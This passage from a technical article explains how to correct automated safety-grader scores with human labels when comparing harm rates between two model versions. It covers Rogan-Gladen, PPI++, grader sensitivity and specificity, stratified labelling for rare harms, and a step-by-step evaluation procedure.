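| --- | --- | --- |
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the uncorrected grades gave the gap the wrong sign, and shared calibration more than doubled the error. Separate Rogan-Gladen estimates avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels as the version of PPI++ in the table. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap by 10 points, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets once per subject, so an unlucky split may partly explain the miss.

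Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology both were clear reasons for distrust, since J was only 0.09 for Gemma and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics the interval included zero, but shared calibration still produced a significant gap when the true gap was almost zero.

A judge can have similar values of J on two versions and still have different error rates, as in the worked example, where J is 0.88 on A and 0.86 on B. The same happened in real data on Fiedler's engineering questions, where J did not differ significantly between Gemma and Qwen, but the judge's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma and 0.80 on Qwen. The true gap was 1.2 points, the uncorrected gap was 9.3, and the gap after the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was 20.8. An evaluator should therefore compare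 sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

Successive versions of the same product can have this problem too. Li compared 20 pairs of neighbouring configurations of coding agents on 250 software issues, using three language models as judges and the projects' own tests as the reference. The uncorrected differences were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. These judges were poor at spotting failures, with median false-positive rates of 40% to 66%, so dividing by J magnified their errors several times. A safety grader with a J near 0.9 would magnify errors far less, but reusing old labels could still make a close comparison less accurate.

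### Why the recommendations differ

Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer PPI++. They simulated 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels and computed 90% intervals. Uncorrected intervals often missed the true value, while intervals from all the corrected methods contained it about 90% of the time or more. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

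They found the same ranking on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. With 10% of the votes as labels, PPI++ intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and had close to 90% coverage. Rogan-Gladen intervals covered the true rate every time, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added no precision here.

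Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because they consider a different kind of labelled data. Their calibration set was collected in advance, perhaps to study the grader's mistakes, and its share of harmful responses differs from the evaluation's. They assume that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the response is harmful, so the error rates are the same in both sets.

Suppose half of the responses in such a calibration set are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%. It misses harmful responses in 5% of the set and wrongly flags another 1%, so the average labelled error is +4 points. PPI would add this to A's flagged rate of 6.4% and give 10.4%, about double the true rate, while Rogan-Gladen would still give the correct 5%.

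Rogan-Gladen remains valid when the harm rate changes if the grader's error rates are stable, whereas PPI is valid for any error rates if the labels are a random sample of the responses under evaluation. An evaluator comparing two versions can draw that random sample herself, but she can't control whether B's style changes the grader's error rates. Collecting fresh random labels on both versions and analysing them with PPI++ is therefore the safer design. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when she can't get new labels and has good evidence that the error rates haven't changed.

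Rogan-Gladen also needs a very accurate grader when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited grades. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 96% at a harm rate of 5%, and 99% at a harm rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any win rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

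### Labelling for rare harms

When harm is rare, most randomly chosen labels go to harmless responses that the grader has already passed. The evaluator can do better by labelling flagged responses more heavily and then weighting the results. She sorts the prompts into four groups, according to whether the grader flagged neither response, only A's, only B's or both. Within each group she labels a random sample, and the estimate is

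$$\hat\Delta_H = \sum_h \frac{P_h}{P}\,\bar W_h,$$

where $P_h$ is the number of prompts in group $h$, $P$ is now the number in all four groups, and $\bar W_h$ is the average human difference among the group's labelled prompts. Each labelled prompt in effect gets a weight of $P_h/n_h$, the number of prompts it represents. The estimate is unbiased under any frozen grader, because the grader only decides which group a prompt belongs to.

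The best allocation makes $n_h$ proportional to $P_h$ times the standard deviation of the human difference in that group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) approximates this standard deviation from the judge's probabilities, so it needs no pilot labels. On one of its datasets, the human labels in the five lowest-rated groups didn't vary, and moving labels out of them left more for groups where outcomes differed. The evaluator has to plan the allocation before labelling starts. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that such a design does not directly apply to labels already collected.

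In the worked example, the grader flags neither response on about 4,720 of the 5,500 prompts. The best way to choose 500 prompts for labelling is to take 280 from this group and 220 from the roughly 780 where it flags at least one response. This gives a standard error of 0.77 points, compared with 0.99 for PPI++ on a random sample.

The next table shows roughly how many labelled prompts the evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting that B is twice as harmful as A, at the two-sided 5% level. It assumes the same grader, independent versions and an unlimited number of graded prompts. Someone has to read two responses for each labelled prompt.

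| Harm rate, A and B | Human labels alone | Random labels with PPI++ | Labels chosen by group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 170 | 115 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 1,700 | 650 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 22,600 | 6,700 |

At the lowest harm rate, nearly all flags are false alarms, and PPI++ with randomly chosen labels saves only 4%, while choosing labels by group saves over 70%.

The figures in the last column are optimistic because they depend on very few missed harms. In the middle row, about 370 of the 650 labelled prompts have no flag on either response, and on average they contain only one harmful response. There is a 30% chance that they contain none, in which case the estimated variance for that group would be zero and the interval much too narrow. Finding no harmful response among 370 from one version is still consistent with 0.8% of its unflagged responses being harmful,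 which is nearly as large as the 1-point gap under test. To expect ten missed harms, the evaluator would need to label about 3,200 unflagged prompts. If she can't label that many, she should report an upper limit on the missed harms alongside the estimate.

### The procedure in order

1. Write down the human labelling standard, the harm categories and the largest acceptable increase in harm. Freeze the grader's parameters, prompt and threshold.
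2. Draw held-out prompts that are also new to the grader. Run A and B side by side and store the responses.
3. Grade all the responses without showing the grader which version wrote them. Estimate the grade gap and its standard error, clustered by template if necessary.
4. Choose prompts for labelling at random, or at random within groups if harm is rare, and record each prompt's chance of selection. Have people label both responses without knowing the version or the grade, and have a second person relabel some of them.
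5. Estimate the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for A and B, with intervals. If labelling was by group, use the weights here too.
6. Compute the corrected difference with PPI++, or with the group weights. Divide by its standard error to test for a harm gap of zero, or compare the upper end of the interval with the margin.
7. Report the grade gap and the harm gap with their intervals, the number of labelled prompts and the number of harmful responses among them. If the two gaps disagree, base any claim about harm on the corrected one.
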